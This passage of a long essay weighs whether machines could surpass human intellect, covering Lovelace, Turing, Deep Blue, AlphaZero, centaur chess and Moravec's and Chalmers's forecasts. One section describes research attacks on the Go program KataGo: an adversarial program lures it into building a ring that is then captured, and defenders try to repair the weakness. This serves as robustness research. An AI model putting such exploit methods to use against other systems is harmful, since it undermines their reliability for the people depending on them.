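Lovelace saw this contrast in Babbage's second design, the Analytical Engine, which was to take its instructions from punched cards like those that controlled the patterns on a Jacquard loom. She calculated that eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations takes 330 rounds of the same three operations, and noted that three cards could direct all 330 rounds if the machine returned to the first card after each one. She thought the idea of using cards had already taken the Engine beyond arithmetic, and that it might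 even compose music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

Babbage never completed the Engine. Turing estimates that it would have been faster than a person but about a hundred times slower than the computer at Manchester, itself a slow machine for 1950. So a slow machine of wheels and cards could have done jobs that an electronic adding circuit cannot do at any speed.

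### What Turing proved in 1936

Turing worked out the general principle in 1936, before electronic computers existed. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given internal state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to go into next. A machine that adds one to a number written in tally strokes needs only two rules: if the square has a stroke, move right; if it is blank, write a stroke and stop. A different table makes a machine for a different job, so each job so far needs its own machine, just as different garden jobs need different tools.

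He then gave a single table, for a universal machine, that can do the work of all the others. Somebody writes another machine's rules on the tape in code, followed by the symbols that machine would have started with. The universal machine looks up the rule that fits the other machine's current state and symbol, makes the change, records the new state and looks up the next rule. Its own table stays the same length, however complicated the machine it imitates. The program for 6 times 7 can go on the tape in the same way.

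Turing proved this only for machines of his own type. The Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that such machines can carry out every algorithm. No one can prove it as a theorem, because people used the idea of an algorithm informally long before they had an exact definition. But all the serious attempts at a definition have covered the same procedures, and mathematicians generally accept the thesis. If it is true, the 1936 result means that one device can run any algorithm, given enough time and tape.

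In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the condition about time and tape. He points out that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, and that two very different machines won't be equivalent in practice if one takes a thousand years to do what the other does in a second. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the theorem. But his conclusion that only something very like wet human tissue could think in a very human-like way goes too far, since a different material might also be fast enough. Turing thought the machines of 1950 were already more than fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He expected programming to be the main difficulty. In this respect the best-known early champion of thinking machines agreed with the weak form of the tool argument, since he didn't think they needed more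 speed.

The theorem also doesn't show that human intellect is an algorithm. It is about machines, and it applies to minds only if some algorithm can do whatever the intellect does, or come close enough. Turing accepted that the nervous system works continuously and not in separate steps like a digital computer, but he argued that the difference need not be detectable. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also works continuously and gives slightly inexact answers. Asked for the value of π, a digital computer could imitate the analyser by choosing at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, giving the middle ones more weight, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Perhaps a computer could imitate a brain in the same way, but someone would have to study brains to establish that.

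Turing's early work also showed that universal machines have limits. Any given machine will answer some yes-or-no questions about the future behaviour of machines wrongly, or never answer them at all. Some people take this as proof that the human mind is superior. Turing replied that nobody had shown the mind to be free of similar limits. He added that a person who finds a question one machine fails to answer correctly has not outdone every machine, because another may answer it correctly.

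The relevance of universality to machine intellect therefore depends on what one thinks intellect is. A computer that simulates a mower doesn't cut the lawn, but a computer that multiplies 6 by 7 produces a real 42. If intellect is like multiplication in this respect, a universal machine needs only the right program to have it. Otherwise, the 1936 result has little relevance to whether machines could surpass human intellect.

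### Lovelace's sentence

At the start of her last note, Lovelace warns readers against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. In her best-known remark, she writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. It can follow mathematical analysis, but it can't anticipate new relations or truths.

Lovelace thought the Engine could produce answers that nobody already had, though it couldn't originate the method for finding them. In an earlier note, she insists that it could work out a formula nobody had solved before, as long as somebody knew which operations to perform. Her example is the motion of the moon. Astronomers had published about 295 of the coefficients that describe it, but when she compared their results, only 101 agreed exactly and fourteen differed even in sign. The Engine could have removed the errors of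 calculation and given numbers that no person had ever got right.

Turing answered the complaint that a machine never does anything really new by saying that people can't be sure their own original work didn't just grow out of what they had been taught. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us. They surprised him all the time, he said, because he calculated hastily and often got his expectations wrong. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs by studying earlier ones.

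These replies seem rather weak. A person who has made a mistake in his own calculation will be surprised by the right answer, whether or not the machine has any originality. Halpern gives the example of a magician who promises to make an elephant disappear. The audience is surprised if the elephant disappears, and even more surprised if the curtain opens and it is still there.

Turing's better reply relies on the fact that a universal machine can imitate any digital machine. The physicist Douglas Hartree had suggested that future machines might learn, though the ones Lovelace knew of didn't seem to have that ability. Turing agreed, but added that if any digital machine can learn, the Analytical Engine could have learned too, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program, because it was a universal machine. Lovelace had no evidence that would have led her to expect this.

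Halpern thinks Lovelace had already settled the question. As he reads her sentence, a computer can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, and it can do *all* of it. The second half explains why computers keep producing feats that look like thought, since people keep finding new things to order them to do. He accuses Turing of a shabby trick for suggesting that Lovelace might not have meant "only" because she didn't write it, and points out that Turing paraphrases her with "only" elsewhere in the paper. But Turing's main reply concerns what a universal machine could do with a program that neither Lovelace nor Babbage had thought of. That reply doesn't depend on the missing word, and Halpern leaves it unanswered.

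Halpern says that the computer executes "preserved human thought". Someone thinks out an algorithm, and the machine carries it out later, any number of times. Crediting the computer with the thinking would be like supposing that a CD player contains an orchestra. This describes the program for 6 times 7 very well, because the programmer had the idea that multiplication is repeated addition, and the five instructions record it. The CD comparison slightly understates what the program does, since a CD plays back one performance while the program can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but it still does so by a human method.

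Halpern adds that Jeeves is marvellous but remains a servant, and that Bertie Wooster is the master. This is an odd example, because in P. G. Wodehouse's stories Jeeves is far cleverer than Wooster. An obedient servant can be his master's intellectual superior, so even if Halpern is right that computers only ever serve human purposes, it doesn't follow that they could never be superior in intellect. That conclusion depends entirely on his denial that computers think.

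### When nobody knows the method

Programs that learn raise the question of what "know how to order it" means. A programmer who writes the list for 6 times 7 knows both how to multiply and how to get the machine to do it. Donald Michie's matchboxes came to play noughts and crosses well as their operator added and removed beads. The operator needs only the second kind of knowledge, because he has to know how to adjust the beads after each game but not which moves are good.

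If Lovelace's phrase covers any result that people know how to bring about, it holds for learning programs, because people ordered the bead-adjusting that produced the good moves. But on this reading it would also hold for almost anything else a machine might do, including things that everybody would call original, as long as a person had started the process. A teacher could equally claim to have ordered her pupil's discoveries. If the phrase means that people must know the method for the task itself, the matchboxes are a small counterexample. This second reading seems closer to what Lovelace meant, since she says that the Engine's province is to help with "what we are already acquainted with".

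Halpern's "preserved human thought" runs into the same difficulty, though more in some cases than in others. A program that learns to recognise cats from pictures that people have sorted preserves thousands of human judgements about which animals are cats. A language model trained on human writing preserves much more. But the operator of the matchboxes supplies only the rules and the result of each match, and nobody's judgement about good moves goes into the beads. Halpern can rightly say that Michie's thought is preserved in the *procedure*, but then the phrase no longer explains where the skill at the game came from.

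He predicts that investigators will open up the learned programs and find "just more software". That may well prove true, but it wouldn't restore the original point. An investigator who works out how a program recognises cats has discovered a method the program was already using.

The argument from universality holds up best. Learning programs run on ordinary digital computers, as Turing's reply to Lovelace requires. He also expected machines to observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs, and called this a possibility of the near future. A digital computer stores its instructions as numbers, so a machine that can change numbers can change its instructions. In Turing's example, 6809430217 might tell the machine to add the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302, with 17 specifying the operation. None of this shows that a learning machine understands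 what it has learned, so Lovelace's critics and defenders can still disagree about that.

### A genius at arithmetic

A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, yet hardly anyone considers it intellectually superior. In *Should We Worry Artificial Neurons Can Now Compute Faster Than The Human Brain?*, Briggs remembers a classmate bringing one to a geometry lesson in 1978. It found the cube root of 513,537,536,512 almost instantly, while a person would need at least a minute by hand. Briggs asks whether the calculator understood what a number was, and concludes that speed does not create awareness.

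He is probably right about the calculator, but its narrowness is a simpler reason not to think it superior. Imagine a man who could find cube roots instantly but couldn't follow a conversation, plan a meal or learn a new game. He would be aware, and he would understand what numbers are. People would call him a prodigy, but not their intellectual superior in general. Narrowness is enough to explain our attitude to the calculator, so that attitude is not evidence that awareness is what counts.

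Familiarity may also affect whether people see a machine as intelligent. Halpern quotes the computer scientist Martha Pollack, who complained that as soon as researchers solve a problem, people stop regarding the solution as AI and see just another computer system. He answers with his own law: "Any sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology." Turing noticed the same reaction but was less pleased with it. He wrote that when people hear how a machine does something, they think the method rather base, whatever it is, because it must be mechanical. If so, an ability can stop counting as a sign of intellect just because someone has explained it, and people might one day react the same way to an explanation of their own thinking.

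Kelly goes further and denies that "smarter than humans" means anything. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and different kinds of memory. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a blue whale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Likewise, he calls the calculator "a genius in math", though it can't do anything else.

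*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives the best reply. Playing centre field in baseball also takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Yet every major-league centre fielder is better at the job than the post's author, because each of them beats him at every one of these skills. Abilities with many dimensions can still be compared when one side is ahead on all of them.

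Suppose a person scores 5 for arithmetic, 5 for conversation and 5 for planning, and a calculator scores 100, 0 and 0. Neither scores higher in all three, so which is smarter depends on how much weight arithmetic gets, and Kelly is right that there is no obvious answer. But a machine that scored 100, 6 and 7 would outscore the person whatever the weights, provided none were negative. So "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning in at least some cases, and the argument should be about whether such a machine is possible.

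Kelly predicts that machines as a class will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single one will do everything better, just as no single industrial machine runs, lifts and cuts better than a person. He relies on an engineer's rule that nobody can get the best of everything at once, so a general-purpose device always does worse than specialised ones. This may be true, but such a device could still outperform us. A professional centre fielder gives up some speed for power and still outruns most people, and human brains have to make trade-offs too. A universal computer also avoids some trade-offs by loading one specialised program after another, but it then needs a good way to choose which one to run, which may be the hardest part.

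A reader of the Princeton post raised a better objection. Everyone knows roughly which skills make a good centre fielder, and scouts can measure them, but it is much less clear that anyone has a similar list for intelligence. Without one, it is hard to say that a machine is ahead on every item. However, general superiority is a matter of results, and people can compare results on tasks without first agreeing on the components of intelligence. They may still disagree about which tasks to include, but the calculator loses on any list that includes more than a little besides arithmetic.

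## Chess and Go programs

Many people saw skill at chess, unlike a talent for cube roots, as proof of a great mind. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played thirty-two chess computers at once in Hamburg. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the four leading manufacturers had sent their top models. He walked from board to board for more than five hours and won every game. In May 1997 he lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and the sixth, and the other three were draws.

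### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards to choose the best move. People wrote the scoring rules. In a simple version, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with smaller adjustments for features such as an exposed king. If White is a knight ahead but has an exposed king, which subtracts half a point, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

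Suppose the program plays White and has two possible moves. After move A, Black has two replies, which lead to scores of +3 and −5. After move B, Black's replies lead to 0 and +1. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B. If it examines B first, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, because A can then be worth no more than −5.

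The number of possible lines of play grows quickly as a chess program looks further ahead. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines of four moves (two by each player) and about 1.8 billion lines of six. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Without shortcuts, it would have needed about nine seconds to look six moves ahead and about three hours to look eight ahead.

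Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who worked on the machine, credit its success to several things besides its fast chips, including complex scoring rules, a database of grandmasters' games and a strong emphasis on searching some lines more deeply than others. Deeper search is important because a score taken in the middle of an exchange can be badly wrong. If White's queen has just captured a pawn and Black is about to take the queen, White is 1 point ahead but will soon be 8 behind.

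Deep Blue was an older kind of chess program with much more speed and better rules. Extra speed lets a chess program look further ahead and find better moves, not just finish sooner. Deep Blue is therefore a fairly good example of narrow superiority that came largely from improving an existing kind of program.

### How AlphaZero learned

Hand-written scoring rules worked well in chess but not in Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist found rules good enough. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned at first from records of human games, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe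 a neural network that starts with random weights and trains as follows:

1. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and a number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
2. The program uses these to guide a search. It tries out continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often, and then plays one of the moves it tried most.
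3. It plays both sides in this way until the rules of the game give a result.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the weights, and the next games use the new network.

The adjustments reduce the loss, (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖², where v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A prediction of 0.5 would have cut it to 0.25. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the proportions in which the search tried the moves, π. If the search spent 90% of its tries on one move and 10% on another while the network rated them equal, this term is about 0.69. It falls to about 0.33 if the network also assigns them 90% and 10%. The last term discourages large weights, θ.

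The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess because it looks ahead. By imitating the search, the network learns to guess those moves immediately, and the next search then starts from better guesses. This is a small example of the kind of loop I. J. Good described, in which each version helps to produce a better one. But AlphaZero's published strength curves rise steeply and then flatten.

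AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program of the traditional kind, after four hours of training. But DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, and one such chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

### The matches with Stockfish

In its first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. chess24 reports complaints that the conditions were unfair because Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute per move, which prevented it from managing its own time. ChessBase pointed out that AlphaZero won 25 of its 28 games with White, which moves first. In other 100-game matches, which started from set openings, AlphaZero sometimes lost more games than it won with Black. In one line of the Sicilian Defence, for example, it won 3, drew 40 and lost 7 of its 50 games with Black.

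DeepMind answered with a longer match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report 1,000 games against Stockfish at three hours each, plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in its world championship. AlphaZero ran on 44 cores and four of Google's specialised chips, so the hardware was still not strictly comparable. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. That gave it about 57% of the points, a clear but not overwhelming win. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* notes that Stockfish did better with a library of prepared openings but still lost.

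AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program. All these opponents were machines, and by then DeepMind would have learned very little from a match against a human champion.

### Does a computer play chess at all?

Halpern argues that Deep Blue's victory shows much less than people think, because "the computer does not play chess at all". He says chess evolved as a challenge to specifically human weaknesses. Players have to concentrate, remember, and sit still for hours without tiring, none of which is difficult for a computer.

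This is true of all chess programs, but it doesn't show that they aren't playing chess. In correspondence chess, people have days for each move and can keep notes, so fatigue and poor memory matter much less. Nobody denies that correspondence players are playing chess.

Halpern's other reason is better. Good players recognise when a position resembles others they have seen. The computer, he says, largely avoids this by "analyzing every position from scratch" and using speed to make up for its weakness at recognising patterns. This describes Deep Blue's enormous search reasonably well. It fits the scoring rules less well, since a rule about weak pawns applies to any position that has them. But people had noticed those patterns and written them down, so the rules fit Halpern's description of a program as preserved human thought.

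Halpern published the essay after AlphaZero's matches, yet his passage on chess discusses only Deep Blue, and the argument about patterns fails for AlphaZero. Its network scores a new position using weights learned from millions of others, which is at least a working equivalent of recognizing a similarity between positions. In the longer match, AlphaZero searched about 60 thousand positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish, so it could hardly have won by being faster. Halpern might answer that AlphaZero still searches far more than any person does, since a grandmaster considers perhaps hundreds of moves before choosing one.

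The contribution of pattern recognition is easier to isolate in a program that doesn't search. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that its network alone, without looking ahead, plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. That strength must come mostly from pattern recognition.

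"Preserved human thought" also describes AlphaZero poorly. As with Michie's matchboxes, people supplied the rules and the learning procedure, but no opinions about which moves were good. The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu noticed that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against accepted theory, and yet stayed in control. Such a move is hard to attribute to any person's thought, and harder to reconcile with Lovelace's remark about originating nothing than any example Turing could offer in 1950.

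AlphaZero may well not know it is playing or care who wins, as Halpern could still argue. But a lack of awareness and purpose is no reason to think that it played without doing the intellectual part of the game.

### People and programs on the same side

A person with a program might still play better than the program alone. Kasparov tried this idea in 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, and became known for promoting such teams, which players called centaurs. Freestyle tournaments later allowed any computer help, and two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a famous one in 2005. According to *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for using computers could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers less well.

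The best measurements come from *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. He used Stockfish 4, a program from 2013, to check the moves in eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, and compared them with games that computers played alone in the same years. Each group had about 850 performances. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but they were slightly behind when he ranked the performances by the average size of their mistakes.

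These results are hard to interpret, partly because a chess program with its own biases measured the mistakes. The computers that made the smallest mistakes also had more time per game than the teams. Human help was probably still useful in 2008, but Regan's figures don't prove it.

No one seems to know exactly when human help stopped being useful. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess* says the mid-2010s but gives no data. The main series of freestyle tournaments had ended by then, and no later experiment of similar size compared the best programs with and without a person. Today's programs are so strong that most games between them are draws, so a small human contribution would be hard to detect. It is fairly safe to say that people now add almost nothing to the choice of moves, and that an ordinary player who overrules the program will usually make things worse.

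Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the human players decided which program to trust when programs gave conflicting advice, and didn't usually add their own chess judgement. That would explain how two amateurs could win, since they needed to be good at managing computers rather than at chess. The post adds that a program now decides which advice to trust.

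The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who describes a final stage, beyond surpassing the best human, in which the machine no longer gains from human help. Chess programs appear to have reached this stage. The person is therefore no longer the better half of the team at choosing chess moves, though a person still decides that there should be a game. In the Tokyo contest, by contrast, the abacus would have done nothing without Matsuzaki.

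### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The most surprising evidence on the other side comes from Go. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network for its response to any position.

The first successful attack exploited a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules in use. The attack won 99.9% of its games, but a simple ban on early passing defeated it completely.

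In the second attack, the program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. With 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

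Yet the attacking program is bad at Go. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the trick by studying the program's games. He then won more than 90% of his own games online against a top-ranked KataGo program, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

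### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had it play 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attack soon stopped working. But after further training, the attacking program found a slightly different version and won 47% of 400 games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, each against a newly trained attack. At 65,536 search steps per move, the results were:

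- KataGo's version of May 2024, after much more practice with ring positions, lost 56% of its games.
- A version that had been through nine rounds of training, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, lost 42%.
- A program with a different type of neural network lost 78%.

KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local way of judging whether a group was safe, which failed on large rings. The last repair tested this explanation by replacing the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself meets an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side learns to exploit it.

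The repairs helped somewhat. The version with nine rounds of training rarely lost to attacks it had already faced, and one new attack beat it 81% of the time at 512 steps but only 4% of the time at 4,096. However, the programs had to learn each variation separately, while people can defend against all of them about equally easily.

### Missing understanding or a blind spot

People who think that machines merely produce the right output will see these failures as evidence for their view. Someone who understands capture knows that the shape of the group makes no difference, and a short explanation can teach a novice to defend a ring. KataGo saw many examples and still failed when the ring was a little longer or the stones inside it were different. Tseng and colleagues found another attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. It then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule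 against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a marker for moves that the rule makes illegal.

On the other hand, people have persistent blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after someone has measured them. Nobody concludes from this that people don't understand length. The contest was also somewhat unfair, because the attacker could practise endlessly against KataGo, which never learned from its defeats. A human champion who forgot each game after playing it might have exploitable habits as well.

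But someone who sees the illusion can fetch a ruler and correct the mistake. KataGo's nearest equivalent is more search, which helps but doesn't always prevent the error. And the unfair practice conditions don't explain why Pelrine's imitation worked, or why human players don't fall for the same trick. These programs seem to lack a general idea of capture that amateurs have, and to have instead an extremely good set of judgements that covers nearly all the positions in ordinary play. This is a gap in understanding, at least if understanding means being able to apply an idea to unfamiliar cases. The programs may still understand something about Go, just as a student who keeps making one mistake in algebra may still understand some of it.

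KataGo gets better results than the best humans against almost any opponent who is trying to play well, but it can lose to someone who plays badly in a particular way. This also complicates the claim that the programs are superior, because a program can be better than humans at one game on average and still make mistakes that no competent person would make.

### One network for each game

Deep Blue's rules about rooks and pawns were useless for anything but chess. AlphaZero is more general in one respect, since almost the same learning procedure and settings worked for three different games. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so the network that had mastered chess couldn't play Go, and its chess training gave it no head start in learning.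 Compared with a person on a list of intellectual tasks, that network would do about as well as the calculator, scoring extraordinarily high on one task and zero on the others.

People also had to supply the rules of each game, a way of representing the board and the definition of a win. Self-play depends on all of these, because the program must play millions of games and learn who won each one. Few other intellectual tasks can be repeated and scored this way. A historian, for example, can't quickly write a million books and use a fixed rule to tell which ones are good. The systems that now work across many subjects therefore began by learning from human writing.

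## Moravec's forecast that growing computer power would produce minds

Some writers expected machines to match people in every subject long before anyone could build one that worked in more than one. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar argues that machines evolve as animals do, only much faster. He isn't reassured that they have little or no consciousness yet, because a mollusc doesn't have much either. He also doesn't think it matters that people have to build them, because red clover needs bees to reproduce. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* recounts that the citizens abandon their inventions in a museum, fearing that machines would swallow up their souls.

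In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine could design its own successors without human help. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Chalmers notes that Good expected one by 2000.

Neither Butler nor Good measured how far machines still had to go. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to.

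### The gap between a computer and a brain

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, calculated that a typical computer was a million times less powerful than a human brain. He treated both as devices that move from one state to another, and counted how many next states each could choose from, measured in bits:

- The PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, carried out a million instructions a second. Each instruction combined one of 2⁵ commands with one of 2⁴ temporary stores and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits. That gives 27 million bits a second. He reduced this to about 10 million, mainly because different instructions can lead to the same result.
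- He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch 1,000 times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits a second.

The brain's figure is 4 million times the reduced figure for the computer, or 1.5 million times the unreduced one, so "a million" rounds the gap down. Moravec found the same ratio by comparing vision programs with the brain's visual cortex, but he mistakenly converted 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. On his own assumptions, the gap was about twelve times larger.

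Twenty years later he used a simpler method. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
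3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

A million PDP-10s amount to only 1 million MIPS, so his target had risen a hundredfold. The shakiest step is the last, which scales up from the retina to the brain by volume. Moravec also says the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, which would return the estimate to 1 million MIPS.

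Moravec thought chess supported the higher figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, or a thirtieth of the power of a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

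Errors of this size have little effect on the forecast. If computers must become G times more powerful and their power doubles every T years, the wait is T × log₂G years. Twenty doublings multiply power by 1,048,576, so closing a millionfold gap takes about 30 years if power doubles every 18 months. Moravec's own rate in 1978, a tenfold fall in the cost of computing every five years, gives almost exactly the same wait. If he had underestimated the gap a hundredfold, the wait would be only ten years longer.

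### From the housefly upwards

Moravec also compared machines with animals. He estimated that Navlab, a vehicle that steered itself along roads with about 100 MIPS, had the mental power of a housefly, which has about 100,000 neurons. He expected robots with more computing power to sense and move like reptiles, then learn like mammals, model their surroundings like primates and eventually reason like humans.

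Moravec had some evidence that programs gain abilities as computers become more powerful. About 1 MIPS was enough for a program to track a white line, 10 to follow a complex patch of grey, and 100 to follow a road. Programs that read print developed in a similar way. At 10 MIPS, people had to design detectors for parts of letters by hand, but above 100 MIPS a program could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

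Moravec blamed slow hardware for much of AI's poor record. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories bought cheaper machines and spread the money among more researchers. Chess was an exception, since computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs eventually explored ten million times as many lines of play as before and improved from dreadful to world-champion play.

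Moravec compared growing computer power to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century.

This order is hard to reconcile with the comparison to animals. Lizards run well but can't prove theorems, so a machine that moved up the animal scale would master movement first and reasoning last. In the flood metaphor, machines prove theorems long before they master movement. Moravec reports that in 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. On his scale, that computer had half the power of a housefly. He can explain this, because he thinks evolution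 made brains good at what survival required and bad at formal proof. But then "housefly level" describes only a computer's power and is a poor guide to what the computer can do.

### What became of the dates

Moravec's forecasts about hardware did well. The comparisons below are rough, because manufacturers now usually count arithmetic operations instead of instructions.

| Forecast | What happened |
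|---|---|
| 1978: a ten-million-dollar computer with the power of a brain by the 21st century | The supercomputer ASCI Red reached about 1 million MIPS, his target at the time, in 1996, but cost several times as much |
| 1978: "truly smart machines by 2010" | No machine of 2010 came close to human ability across many subjects |
| 1998: supercomputers more than powerful enough within a decade | The supercomputer Roadrunner reached about 1 billion MIPS in 2008, ten times his new target |
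| 1998: 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030 | Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, reached it in 2025 at about $2,000 |

Moravec based the date of 2010 on a loose analogy with evolution, which took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach us. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and, in his view, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he reasoned that another thirty years should produce truly smart ones.

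By Moravec's own measure, several laboratories had computers with the power of a brain before 2010, but nobody knew how to make them do what a brain does. He had considered software in 1978, when he called the time needed to write the right programs a matter of controversy and added that many critical experiments were impossible on such small, slow computers. This is a good reason to expect more power to help, since faster machines let researchers try more programs. But the date of success then also depends on how hard the right program is to find, which MIPS don't measure.

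The formula T × log₂G works only if the starting point and the goal are on the same scale. Computing power is such a scale, because 100 million MIPS is a hundred thousand times 1,000 MIPS. If a machine also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, no number of doublings will supply it.

### Methods that people can extend

Chalmers's 2010 argument depends much less on hardware trends than Moravec's forecast does. He relies on what he calls an extendible method to get from a machine of human-level intelligence to a more intelligent one. This is a method of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones.

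Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children but, as he remarks, better sex wouldn't make the children geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit. A crude simulation of a woman's brain might lack some of her abilities, and a better one would restore them, but even a perfect one would only be as intelligent as she is.

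Chalmers thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution differ from brain emulation because people can usually keep improving a program or a learning procedure. The Go programs fit this fairly well. A program that only predicted a master's moves would be a kind of copy, but AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its training target wasn't limited to human play. Chalmers also thinks emulated brains could help people find a method that can be extended, so starting with copying needn't prevent further progress.

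To conclude that machines would far exceed human intelligence, he needs a further assumption, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and admits that it could fail. In his example, a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … is about 1.21, so the machines would improve forever but never get more than about 21% beyond where they started.

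Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version requires only that some ability, such as programming, improves the ability to build systems that have more of it, and that abilities people care about increase along with it. The second condition has to be judged separately for each ability, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness.

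Chalmers's extension step starts from a machine that already has human-level intelligence. A method could be easy to extend from 1% of human ability to 5% and still stop well short of human level, which is the main objection to forecasts like Moravec's.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

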